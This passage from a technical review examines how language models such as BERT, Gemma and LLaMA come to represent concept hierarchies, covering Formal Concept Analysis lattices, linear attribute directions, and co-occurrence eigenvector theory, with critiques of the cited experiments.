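| Average linkage | 35.2% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 29.5% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| Single linkage | 34.8% | 28.7% | 31.5% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.8% |
| Bisecting k-means | 32.9% | 28.7% | 30.6% | 34.4% | 21.8% | 26.7% |

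A precision of 29.3% means that the average group overlapped its best match by that much, not that 29.3% of the groups were correct. Two sets of ten nouns would score about the same if they shared four or five nouns. The recall figure for tourism is more impressive. For a typical category in the hand-built hierarchy, the program had found a recognisably similar group without using any sentence that named the category.

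Recall is also easier to raise than precision, because a program that proposes more groups has more chances of a good match. Formal Concept Analysis proposed far more groups than clustering at low thresholds, and its precision for tourism was the lowest of the five methods. The researchers therefore also compared hierarchies of similar size, using a combined score that includes how many of the reference nouns each hierarchy contained. On that score, the method's lead in tourism shrank from about six points to less than one, but it still led by about four in finance. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the tourism lead at similar size may be due to chance.

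The measure cannot distinguish between two possible causes of low precision. Some groups are accidental, while others may be sensible groups that the person who built the reference hierarchy didn't include, perhaps because they have no name. In one of the researchers' small examples, adding a group of "planable" things to a perfect hierarchy lowers precision from 100% to 90%, although people do plan things and might want a list of them. The measure therefore penalises the sort of concept that is supposed to be an advantage of learning from use.

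Still, accidents were clearly common, as an attempt to fill gaps in the table showed. In the tourism data, the average noun had about 178 of the 9,738 possible attributes. Almost 98% of the cells were therefore empty, some surely only because the combination hadn't appeared in the text. To fill the gaps, the researchers looked for pairs of nouns that were each other's closest match in the verbs they occurred with, then gave each noun the other's attributes. Many pairs made sense, such as city and town, or bus and car. Others didn't, such as basilica and hair dryer, pilgrimage and whirlpool, or art exhibition and washing machine. These pairs probably arose because rare nouns occur with few verbs, so sharing one or two can make them each other's closest match.

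Filling the gaps made the hierarchies worse with every similarity measure the researchers tried. With one measure, adding 5,129 pairs to the existing 525,912, an increase of about 1%, reduced the combined score for tourism from 44.7% to 39.5%. This drop removed most of the method's lead over clustering.

Cimiano and colleagues regarded the learned hierarchies as approximations and did not believe in building an ontology without people to check it. They warned that a corpus gives a very limited view of its domain, that some similarities in it are accidental, and that a fact can be relevant even if the text doesn't mention it. For example, financial journalists have little reason to mention that people ride bikes, and on one measure the closest matches in the Reuters finance news were "moment" for "bike" and "oil" for "automobile".

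## A lattice of concepts read out of BERT

Most cells in the tourism table that Cimiano and colleagues built were empty. A language model can fill every cell, since it assigns a probability to any combination of words, including combinations absent from its training data. Xiong and Staab therefore filled their tables by prompting BERT, and used Formal Concept Analysis only to turn the finished tables into hierarchies. They support the method with two lemmas and experiments on three tables.

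### From fill-in sentences to a lattice

Xiong and Staab treat a sentence as a pattern with one gap for an object g and another for an attribute m. In "German is the official language of Austria", the object is Austria, the attribute is German, and the pattern b is "___ is the official language of ___". BERT can lower its pretraining loss by learning which objects have which attributes. Learning which languages go with Austria helps it predict "German" when that word is hidden, and learning which regions go with German helps it predict "Austria".

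To get this information back out of BERT, one can fill in "Austria", hide the language, and note the probability that BERT gives to each language in the table:

score(g, m) = p(m | pattern b, object g)

Repeating this for every region produces a graded formal context, which has a number in each cell instead of a cross or a blank. The numbers depend on the wording, so Xiong and Staab wrote three patterns for each table and took either the average or the highest of the results. They then rescaled the numbers and put a cross wherever a number exceeded a threshold. The best threshold was about 0.5 or 0.6, depending on how they rescaled. The method needs no further training and takes less than a minute.

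These invented numbers illustrate the last step:

| | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| France | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belgium | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Switzerland | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland get crosses for both German and French, so they form a concept that lies below both the German-speaking regions and the French-speaking regions. At a threshold of 0.65, Belgium would lose its cross for German and drop out of the group.

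Xiong and Staab found this group in the lattice they built from BERT. They call it a latent concept because nobody had defined it in advance.

### What the two lemmas establish

Lemma 1 is about whether sentences contain enough information to recover the table at all. Suppose that a true table I₀ generates a data set D of N sentences, each of which fills a pattern with an object and an attribute. Xiong and Staab prove that some procedure F recovers the table from the sentences:

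F(D) → I₀ almost surely as N → ∞

"Almost surely" means with probability one. Their example of such a procedure adds one to a cell whenever the object and the attribute occur in the same sentence, and rescales the counts at the end. If the table has q cells, the probability that the total error exceeds some small number ε is at most

2q · exp(−2Nε² / q²)

which falls to zero as N grows.

The proof holds only if the share of sentences that contain a pair settles at the value the true table has for that pair, so an object must never appear with an attribute it lacks. Real text often breaks this rule. "Penguins cannot fly" contains both "penguin" and "fly", and a history of Europe will often mention France and German in the same sentence. The counting procedure ignores the pattern, so it would treat both sentences as evidence that the object has the attribute. The proof also assumes that writers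 eventually mention every true pair, but Brewster and colleagues expected writers to leave out what everyone knows.

A bigger problem is that the lemma does not favor either hypothesis. It does not require an attribute to be something like flying or hunting. "Raptor" could be a column of the table, and "an owl is a raptor" would then be another pattern with its gaps filled by an object and an attribute. The lemma would also hold for a collection made up entirely of such statements.

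The result is also about counting, and it doesn't prove that BERT's training arrives at the same table. Xiong and Staab address this gap by interpreting the training loss as three parts, one each for guessing the object, the attribute, and the other words of the pattern. The first two parts reward a model for learning which objects go with which attributes. This is plausible, but the model could still learn these pairings badly.

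Lemma 2 explains why the wording of the pattern matters. It uses conditional mutual information, or CMI, which measures how much knowing the object reveals about the attribute once the pattern is fixed. Z stands for anything else that influences which words go in the gaps, and H(Z | b) is the uncertainty about Z that remains after reading the pattern. Then

CMI(g; m | b) − CMI(g; m | Z, b) ≤ 2H(Z | b)

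For example, "the crane can ___" might be about a bird or a machine, and Z could be the intended meaning. Some of the apparent connection between "crane" and "lift" then comes from Z. "The crane is an animal that can ___" makes clear that the crane is a bird, so H(Z | b) is zero and none of the measured connection comes from Z. The proof relies on the assumption that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

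Xiong and Staab conclude that the accuracy of the lattice depends mainly on how well the pattern isolates the relation. This leads them towards patterns that name the category, such as their three animal patterns, which all contain the word "animal".

### How well BERT filled the tables

The region table records the official languages of 165 regions and comes from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. People compiled the animal table, which covers 354 animals and 25 behaviours that help tell them apart, such as living on land. The disease table matches 122 diseases with 33 symptoms.

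The researchers first tested whether BERT ranks correct attributes above incorrect ones. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. When matching regions to languages, BERT-base scored 0.842 with the highest-scoring of the three patterns and put the correct language first 75% of the time. The baseline, which measures the distance between BERT's embeddings of the region and the language, scored 0.340 and was right 25% of the time. A larger and a smaller version of BERT did about as well as BERT-base.

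On animals, BERT-base scored about 0.21. If the test ranks each correct behaviour among all 25, even a perfect ordering would score only about 0.29, because an average animal has about ten of the behaviours and only one can come first. A random ordering would score about 0.15. But BERT put only 49% of the correct behaviours in its top ten, compared with 40% for a random ordering on the same assumption.

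The second test was to classify objects into concepts by deciding whether each object had all of a concept's attributes. The table below gives the results for the highest-of-three version. F1 is again the F-measure, and mean average precision measures how high the correct answers rank. The last column is the share of cells in the true table that have a cross.

| Table and model | F1 | Baseline F1 | Mean average precision | Baseline | Cells with a cross |
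|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, BERT-base | 0.703 | 0.214 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| Regions, BERT-large | 0.709 | 0.231 | 0.701 | 0.028 | 2.6% |
| Animals, BERT-base | 0.620 | 0.269 | 0.413 | 0.393 | 40.3% |
| Animals, BioBERT | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.382 | 0.385 | 40.3% |
| Diseases, BioBERT | 0.611 | 0.345 | 0.389 | 0.256 | 6.8% |

The region results are good, but the animal results are much weaker than the F1 column suggests. A random ordering has a mean average precision roughly equal to the share of correct answers. For animals this is about 0.40 if the tested concepts are about as common as crosses in the table, and every model and baseline scored close to that. The region baseline is consistent with the same assumption, since its score of 0.027 is almost exactly the share of crosses in the region table. The animal F1 scores are also close to what a trivial method would get. Answering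 yes for every animal and every behaviour would give an F1 of about 0.57, not far below BERT's 0.62.

The point is clearer with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. Its baseline did as well on animals as the method. Xiong and Staab describe BioBERT's good F1 on animals as an interesting exception, but don't discuss the baseline.

BERT had still learned something about animals. When Xiong and Staab plotted the animals using the numbers in their rows, the ones that fly were clearly separate from the ones that don't. BERT may be good at a few salient behaviours and poor at most of the rest. But the evidence is thinnest for animals, the case closest to the argument about eagles and owls.

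Xiong and Staab suggest that regions and languages did better because Wikipedia mentions them more often. As evidence, they report that ordinary BERT did poorly on diseases, while BioBERT and another biomedical model did much better, and that common diseases gave better results than rare ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) is consistent with this, reporting lower scores for BERT on facts matched to web text than on facts matched to Wikipedia pages. But an effect of frequency doesn't favour either hypothesis, because text that mentions a disease more often probably also defines it more often.

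The region table was also easier for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Only about 190 of its 7,425 cells have a cross, so most regions can have only one official language, and the region's name often suggests which one, as with Iceland and Icelandic. *E-BERT* (2019) identified this problem in an earlier test of BERT's factual knowledge. People with Italian-sounding names usually did speak Italian, so BERT could often answer correctly by guessing from the name, without knowing the fact. The paper deleted the questions with helpful names, and its filter for people's names removed 58% of the questions about native languages. A similar filter on the region table would show how much of the 0.842 depends on names.

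### Whether definitions could have done the work

Xiong and Staab argue against the definitional hypothesis on the grounds that definitions are rare outside Wikipedia and handbooks. But *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, gives its training text as 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. About three quarters of the training text therefore came from Wikipedia, which their argument exempts. Wikipedia articles usually open by defining their subject, so the training text probably included definitions of most of the animals and nearly all the regions in the tables. BERT's developers left out Wikipedia's lists and tables, so the model couldn't copy official languages from a table of facts, but the running text of an article on a country often gives the official language too.

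The best reply is that a sentence can be in the training text without having much effect on what the model learns. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this effect in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, using prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". They searched Wikipedia and the books for three things that might lead BERT to a particular answer, then compared closely matched cases with and without each. They didn't retrain BERT on altered text, so their estimates are reliable only if they accounted for everything else that affects its answers.

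| What the training text contains | Effect on BERT-base, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The exact sentence, with the answer in it | 3.0 |
| The answer more often than any other with this wording | 12.4 |
| The answer more often than any other with this subject | 18.5 |

So the habit of choosing whatever word most often accompanies the subject had a large effect, and the exact sentence had only a small one. This supports Xiong and Staab, because it suggests that BERT relies on many sentences more than on any single statement. Results for 25 retrained copies of BERT were similar. But the pattern doesn't hold for all models of this type. RoBERTa, a related model that the researchers trained on the same text, was influenced more by the wording (16.6 points) than by the subject (5.8).

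However, the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Elazar and colleagues counted a sentence as an exact match only if it was identical down to the commas. A search for "Vienna is the capital of Austria" would miss "Vienna, the capital of Austria" and "Austria's capital is Vienna", though both state the same fact. Both would count only as sentences in which Vienna and Austria occur together. The 18.5 points may therefore include a good deal of learning from explicit statements that were worded differently.

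The same study also casts doubt on what the patterns measure. BERT tended to complete "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France", just as it did without the "not". If BERT partly ignores the wording, a high probability for "German" after "the official language of Austria is" might only mean that "German" and "Austria" often occur together. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which popularised this kind of test, warned that BERT might have learned associations from co-occurrence without understanding the sentences. That would still be learning from patterns of word use, but it would fit the broad distributional hypothesis better than Xiong and Staab's narrower version, which requires contexts that describe attributes.

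Some evidence suggests that models have trouble learning from plain statements in general. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models given further training on simple narrative text tended to learn which words occur together and missed the underlying fact. Text that only implied the fact worked better. The study covered only models that were already pretrained, not models learning from scratch.

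Another objection is that "The ___ is an animal that can ___" has the shape of a dictionary definition, which names a category and then adds a distinguishing feature. A model that had memorised many definitions would presumably do well on such a prompt. Xiong and Staab could fairly answer that a prompt needn't resemble the text the model was trained on, just as asking a child "which animals can fly?" doesn't assume that the child learned from a textbook. They could add that averaging over three wordings worked nearly as well for BERT-base as choosing the best one (0.823 against 0.842), which would be surprising if BERT had just memorised a sentence. But this is a weak test, because all three region patterns contain the phrase "official language".

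No experiment in the paper tests the two hypotheses against each other. That would have required changing the training text, or at least comparing concepts that the text defines with similar ones that it doesn't. The region table couldn't have settled the matter, because "German is the official language of Austria" gives an attribute of Austria and names no category, and the definitional hypothesis implies nothing about whether BERT will learn such attributes. But Xiong and Staab mainly asked how predicting hidden words could lead to a hierarchy at all, and their method shows that a table of attributes read from BERT can produce one without anybody supplying the categories.

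BioBERT's results on diseases are perhaps the paper's most useful evidence. If biomedical writers leave out basic facts, as Brewster and colleagues argued, BioBERT should have seen few definitions of asthma, yet it correctly linked asthma with coughing and chest pain. However, medical texts often state symptoms directly.

Finally, the analysis groups Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland as regions where people speak both German and French. Xiong and Staab present such groups as concepts that BERT has discovered beyond human definitions. But Formal Concept Analysis finds such groups in any table. It would find this one in a table compiled from an atlas, and it would find groups with arbitrary members in a table filled in at random. The members here are correct, so BERT must have linked each country with both languages. That doesn't show that BERT has combined the two facts, or that it ever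 treats the three countries as a group. One could test this by teaching a model something new about Belgium and Switzerland and checking whether it extends this to Luxembourg more readily than to Austria or France.

### Attributes as directions in larger models

The fill-in method suits BERT, but for GPT-family models the gap would have to come at the end of every pattern. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) avoids this restriction by using the embeddings directly instead of patterns.

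The starting point is an existing idea, the linear representation hypothesis. One can think of an embedding as a point in a space with many dimensions. The hypothesis is that an attribute such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction in that space. The further an animal's point lies in this direction, the more strongly the model associates the animal with flying.

Xiong adds a threshold to each direction. If v is the embedding of an object g, d is the direction for an attribute m, and τ is the threshold, then

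g has m if v · d ≥ τ

The product v · d measures how far the point lies in direction d. All points beyond the threshold form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. In Xiong's example with flying, hunting and swimming, the dove lies only in the half-space for flying and the wolf only in the one for hunting. The eagle lies in both, so it falls in the region for birds of prey. Adding an attribute to a concept gives a smaller region inside the original one, which orders concepts from general to specific.

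In practice the boundary is blurred, so Xiong converts the distance from the threshold into a probability and puts a cross in the table if the probability is high enough. The paper's main theorem is that the resulting table always produces a complete concept lattice. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that this is a standard result of Formal Concept Analysis for any such table, so it would hold even for random points and random directions. Evidence that language models have this structure must therefore come from the experiments, in particular from whether the directions match real attributes.

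Xiong took five groups of words from WordNet, ranging from about 1,000 events to 7,700 plants. WordNet gives the categories but doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used the language model GPT-4o to generate between 60 and 184 attributes for each group and label which objects have each one. For each attribute, a standard statistical method found the direction that best separates the embeddings of the objects labelled as having it from the rest. The threshold for having the attribute is halfway between the averages of the two sets along that direction.

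The experiments tested the program on two tasks: identifying which objects have which attributes, and determining whether one concept falls under another. For the second task, the program checked how well the narrower concept matches the attributes prominent in the broader one. For example, owls score highly on the attributes typical of birds, but birds in general need not score highly on those typical of owls. The table gives F1 scores in percent for LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and for a simpler baseline that uses averages of embeddings.

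| Domain | Attributes: fitted directions | Baseline | Categories: fitted directions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Two other models, Gemma and Mistral, gave broadly similar results, although Mistral was weaker on categories and fell below its baseline on plants. Larger versions of LLaMA did only slightly better on animals, plants and food but much better on the two abstract domains.

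These results for animals are better than BERT's, partly because the directions were fitted to labelled examples, whereas Xiong and Staab gave BERT no labels. With so many dimensions, a fitted direction can pick up almost any difference between the two sets of words. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would be a stronger control than a random baseline. The labels also came from GPT-4o, so the first test partly measures how closely two language models agree.

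Names may help here as well. Xiong represents each WordNet entry by averaging the embeddings of its synonyms, and the synonyms for the German shepherd include "German shepherd dog" and "German police dog", which both contain the category name "dog". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that BERT could benefit from this kind of overlap in a few relations, including membership of a broader class.

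Xiong also tests two operations on concepts. The meet of two concepts is what falls under both, and the join is the narrowest concept that covers both. The top results for the join of the eagle and the falcon correctly include "raptor" and "bird". The meets are less convincing. The results for the meet of the dog and the wolf include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", none of which is a wolf, so they look more like a list of similar animals than an intersection.

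The formula may be part of the trouble, because it seems to be the wrong way round. It scores each attribute by taking the lower of the two concepts' values for a meet and the higher for a join. But a bird of prey has the flight of birds and the hunting of predators, so the meet of "bird" and "predator" should score highly on both, which requires the higher values. The method still ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than its baselines did for both operations, which is hard to explain unless the printed formula is a mistake.

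Even if all the results hold up, they describe what a model has learned and give almost no evidence about which sentences it learned from. LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral had finished training before the experiments began, and Xiong didn't compare models trained on different text. A model that had learned "owl" from a dictionary entry listing feathers, flight and hunting could end up with the same directions as one that had seen the word only in stories. At most, the results fit the distributional account's prediction that a model's categories should follow from its attributes. A model that had learned its categories purely as labels might place "owl" under "bird" without linking it to feathers or flight. But full definitions usually give the attributes together with the category, so learning from definitions would lead to much the same arrangement.

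## Category trees in word co-occurrence counts

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) counted how often English nouns occur near each other in Wikipedia and found that words closer together in WordNet's category tree co-occur more often. They then proved that, under idealised conditions, this pattern alone makes embeddings separate broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish.

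### From counts to coordinates

Nava and Wyart first removed every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun. They then counted all pairs up to 16 places apart in the same article, giving neighbours 16 times as much weight as words 16 places apart. Common words often meet by chance, so the raw counts need correcting. If P_ij is the share of all weighted co-occurrences that involve words i and j, and P_i and P_j are the two words' overall shares, chance predicts P_i · P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has a cell for every pair of words:

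M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

A cell is zero if two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. It always lies between −2 and 2. M* is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), which the PPMI score for Hearst patterns also uses:

M*_ij = 2 tanh(PMI_ij / 2)

PMI and M* are almost equal when two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. For words that co-occur twice as often as that, PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67.

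To relate M* to categories, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs of words at each distance in WordNet, from zero to six steps, and fitted a curve to the averages:

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

The last column of this table converts the fitted values back into ratios.

| Steps apart | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | about 120 times |
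| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The step from these numbers to embeddings uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M* is a list of scores, one for each word. Replacing each score with a weighted sum of all the scores, using that word's row of M* as the weights, multiplies every score in the list by the same number, called the eigenvalue. Most other lists would change their pattern. If an eigenvector gives animal words positive scores and plant words negative ones, a large eigenvalue means that words in the same group co-occur much more than words in different groups.

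Nava and Wyart rely on an earlier result about word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns embeddings from neighbouring words. It learns approximately these coordinates:

coordinate of word i in direction k = √(eigenvalue k) × (score of word i in eigenvector k)

The words therefore spread out most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and an embedding with few dimensions keeps only those eigenvectors.

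### What the theorems require

Both theorems assume a full binary tree, in which every category above the bottom level has two subcategories. They also assume that M*_ij depends only on the distance between i and j.

By Theorem 1, one can choose the eigenvectors so that each has one of two forms. A level pattern gives the same score to all words at the same depth. A split pattern belongs to a single branching point, such as the one where animals divide into birds and fish. Words at the same depth on one side share a score, words at that depth on the other side get the opposite score, and every word not below the branching point gets zero. The proof uses symmetry. A word outside the branch is equally far from matching words on the two sides, so their contributions cancel.

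Theorem 2 adds the assumption that f is positive and strictly decreasing. Then:

- The largest eigenvalue belongs to a level pattern in which every word has a positive score.
- The strongest split pattern at each branching point gives all words on one side the same sign.
- Broader splits have strongest patterns at least as strong as those of finer splits. If λ(h) is the largest eigenvalue for a split with h levels below it, λ(L) ≥ λ(L−1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1).

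The appendix shows that the last result holds even if f doesn't decrease. It follows from the symmetry of the tree, because the matrix for a small split is a corner of the matrix for a larger one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The decrease does matter for the signs, because without it the strongest pattern might put "animal" on the opposite side from "bird" and "fish".

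The results extend to trees with three or more branches at every point. WordNet is irregular, so they hold for it only approximately.

### Seven words worked through

Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "flower" and "tree" under "plant".

The split between birds and fish is the easier one to calculate. Give "bird" a score of +1, "fish" −1 and the other words zero. The new score for "bird" is

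f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and the new score for "fish" is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so its score stays at zero. The pattern has survived, and its eigenvalue is 1.80. The same calculation gives 1.80 for flowers and trees.

For the split between animals and plants, give "animal" a score of a, and "bird" and "fish" a score of b. "Plant" gets −a, "flower" and "tree" get −b, and "organism" gets zero. The new scores are

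- animal: [f(0) − f(2)] a + 2[f(1) − f(3)] b = 1.801a + 1.047b
- bird: [f(1) − f(3)] a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] b = 0.524a + 2.105b

The pattern survives if these equal λa and λb for the same number λ. Eliminating a and b gives

(λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 1.047 × 0.524 ≈ 0.55

which has the solutions λ = 2.71 and λ = 1.20. With λ = 2.71, b is 0.87 times a, so "animal", "bird" and "fish" are all on one side. The broad split therefore has an eigenvalue of 2.71, compared with 1.80 for the finer splits, and comes first.

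Applying the same method to the level patterns completes the list:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words on the same side |
| 2.71 | animal, bird, fish against plant, flower, tree |
| 1.80 | bird against fish |
| 1.80 | flower against tree |
| 1.73 | mainly organism against the four most specific words |
| 1.20 | animal, flower, tree against plant, bird, fish |
| 1.06 | animal and plant against the other five |

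An embedding with only two dimensions would separate animals from plants but not birds from fish. Two more dimensions would add a finer split within animals and another within plants.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested these predictions on 11,735 nouns that each have one meaning in WordNet and a single token in the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma 2B. They drew binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, with three levels of splits. Only 21 starting words had enough suitable descendants, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each.

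For each tree, the researchers compared the strongest k patterns in the embeddings with the strongest k that the fitted curve predicts. A score of 1 means the two sets of patterns span the same space, and random directions would score k/15 on average. The word2vec-style embeddings scored well above a control that shuffled embeddings among the words. They also scored higher than a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 embeddings but shuffled their positions in the tree. The paper plots these scores as curves and gives no exact values.

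The word2vec test is less independent than it sounds, because Nava and Wyart calculated the 2,048-dimensional embeddings directly from M*, the same matrix the fitted curve came from, instead of training word2vec. The test still shows that the average curve describes individual trees reasonably well, which might not have been true if pairs varied a lot around the average. But it couldn't have revealed a source of category structure other than co-occurrence.

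Gemma is a better test because it learned its embeddings by next-token prediction on 3 trillion tokens, rather than having them built from M*. The researchers tested its unembeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to score each possible next token. These also matched the predictions much better than shuffled embeddings did. In the seven-word example, the strongest pattern had the same sign for all seven words, the next separated animals from plants, and later patterns made finer splits.

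With smaller trees of seven words, 144 starting words qualified, and most beat the stricter control. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, so the theory describes the output vocabulary better than the representations a model computes while processing its input.

### Park and colleagues' explanation

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, explain hierarchical geometry by the effects that concept directions must have. If a model has a direction for "animal", moving its internal state in that direction should make animal words more likely without changing unrelated features. Replacing a bird with a fish should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the word is an animal.

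This requirement implies that the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to the direction for "animal". In two dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 1) and "fish" (1, −1). Moving from "bird" to "fish" changes only the second number, so the first can still be used to tell that the word names an animal. Park and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

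Nava and Wyart ran the same check on embeddings calculated from their fitted curve alone. The angles were again close to right angles, but they varied more than in Gemma. A model could therefore have this geometry without having learned to keep "animal" separate from "bird" for any purpose. The two explanations are compatible, since word counts might produce an arrangement that the model then uses. But finding right angles in a model is not good evidence for Park and colleagues' explanation in particular.

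The right angles may not be evidence of a hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports similar ones for opposites such as joy and sadness, for random groupings such as toaster, penguin and jelly, and for untrained embeddings. It attributes them to whitening, a rescaling step that pushes the vocabulary's embeddings apart, and to the space having thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles anyway. Park replied that when the researchers estimated each concept from a separately chosen set of words, shuffled embeddings lost the right angles but the real ones kept them.

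Nava and Wyart also chose the words separately for each concept, so this reply also applies to their version of the check. Their main result doesn't depend on right angles, and it held for Gemma without whitening. But like Park and colleagues' method, it covers only single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player", as an example of what this leaves out.

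### Definitions inside the counts

Nava and Wyart call their theory distributional, which is accurate in the broad sense that it relies only on which words occur together. But "owl" and "bird" may co-occur partly because people write sentences like "an owl is a bird", which add to the count for that pair in the same way as "the owl chased a smaller bird". The counts therefore mix explicit statements about categories with ordinary use, and a learner that relied entirely on the statements might produce the same tree.

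The choice of Wikipedia, with its opening definitions, makes this more likely. Removing the words that aren't nouns also brings "owl" and "bird" closer together in a sentence that defines an owl, which increases its weight. (Nava and Wyart did exclude articles of fewer than 500 words, which probably removed many stubs that contain little except a definition.)

How much this matters depends on what share of the co-occurrences comes from statements of category. On the fitted curve, a word and its immediate hypernym co-occur 1.80 times as often as expected by chance, so the excess is 0.80 out of 1.80, or 44%. If explicit statements made up about that share of a typical pair's weighted co-occurrences, deleting them would bring the pair down to chance level. If they made up 5%, the ratio would fall only to about 1.71. Hearst's counts suggest that such statements are a tiny share of all text, but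 they could be a much larger share of the passages where "owl" and "bird" occur together.

The counts for "bird" and "fish" may contain explicit statements too, because a phrase like "animals such as birds and fish" puts the two words close together. A borderline case is "An owl landed on the fence. The bird looked tired", where the second sentence treats the owl as a bird without stating that it is one. Writers often do this to avoid repeating a word, and the counts include it because they cross sentence boundaries.

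The seven-word tree gives an idea of what could depend on explicit statements. Suppose, as an extreme case, that deleting them brought every word down to chance level with all its hypernyms but left the other pairs alone. The equations for the animal–plant split become

- animal: 1.801a − 0.097b
- bird: −0.048a + 2.105b

The largest eigenvalue is now 2.12, so this split still comes before the one between birds and fish, whose eigenvalue is 1.80. "Bird" and "fish" are still on the opposite side from "flower" and "tree", because they co-occur a little more with each other. But a is now about −0.3b, which puts "animal" slightly on the side of the plants. The embeddings would still group the members correctly but would no longer connect them with their category's name.

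So ordinary word use might be enough for a model to learn the groups, while it relies heavily on explicit statements to learn their names. Testing only whether broad splits come first would not reveal this difference.

### The missing deletion test

One could test the prediction about missing explicit statements on the counts by deleting those statements, counting the words again and checking whether the tree is still there. The filter would have to catch phrases such as "the owl, a nocturnal bird" as well as Hearst patterns. As a control, one would delete the same number of sentences that contain the same pairs of words but don't state a category. If both deletions degraded the tree equally, explicit statements would matter only because they add to the counts.

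Deleting every sentence that contains both "owl" and "bird" would be a mistake, because it would also remove the ordinary uses and push the pair's cell in M* towards −2, as if writers were avoiding the combination.

No published study seems to have run this test on a category tree. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) came closest in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. They deleted every sentence containing both words of a known pair, such as "cat" and "feline", retrained word2vec, and tested it on analogies such as "human is to primate as cat is to what?" The table shows how often the model found the right category word for animals.

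| Training text | Sentences deleted | Right word first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, complete | 0 | 9.6% | 41.1% |
| Without sentences containing a pair | 3,410 | 8.4% | 37.5% |
| Without sentences containing any two of the test's 100 words | 93,258 | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| The same, with replacement sentences | 93,258 | 4.4% | 29.3% |
| Wikipedia, complete | 0 | 20.1% | 57.6% |
| Without sentences containing a pair | 11,723 | 16.8% | 52.7% |
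| Without sentences containing any two of the test's 100 words | 77,632 | 14.4% | 47.4% |

Deleting the pairs had only a small effect, even though it removed both definitions and ordinary uses. This is evidence that a program doesn't need a direct statement for each pair. The stronger deletion hurt results much more on the web pages, but partly because it removed so many occurrences of the words. Adding sentences that contained the words separately raised the top-ten score from 9.8% to 29.3%.

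However, Chiang and colleagues used only one category word for each animal, so "a cat is an animal" could stay in the text when they removed the places where "cat" and "feline" appeared together. Analogies are also a poor measure of hierarchy, because "feline" is likely to be near "cat" whether or not the program has learned which term is broader. They acknowledge earlier findings that looking for nearby words does well on some analogies.

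A related experiment suggests why the tree might survive. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the names of the months, whose embeddings form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained after they removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, because other seasonal words provided the missing information. "Ski", for example, occurs more with "December" than with "August", which helps to place both months. Number words, which have no season, didn't restore the circle.

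Words like "nest", "feather" and "wing" might connect "owl" with "bird" in the same way, but Karkada and colleagues' proof doesn't automatically extend to this case. It assumes that the deletion affects a fixed number of cells while the vocabulary grows, as with the 12 months. Almost every noun has a hypernym, so deleting the statements that give a noun's category would affect more cells as the vocabulary grew. Any word that helps place "bird" near "owl" would also have to show which of them is the category.

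*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removes some or all of the 53 category names, but only from the labels used in image training. The language model had already learned from text that contained those names.

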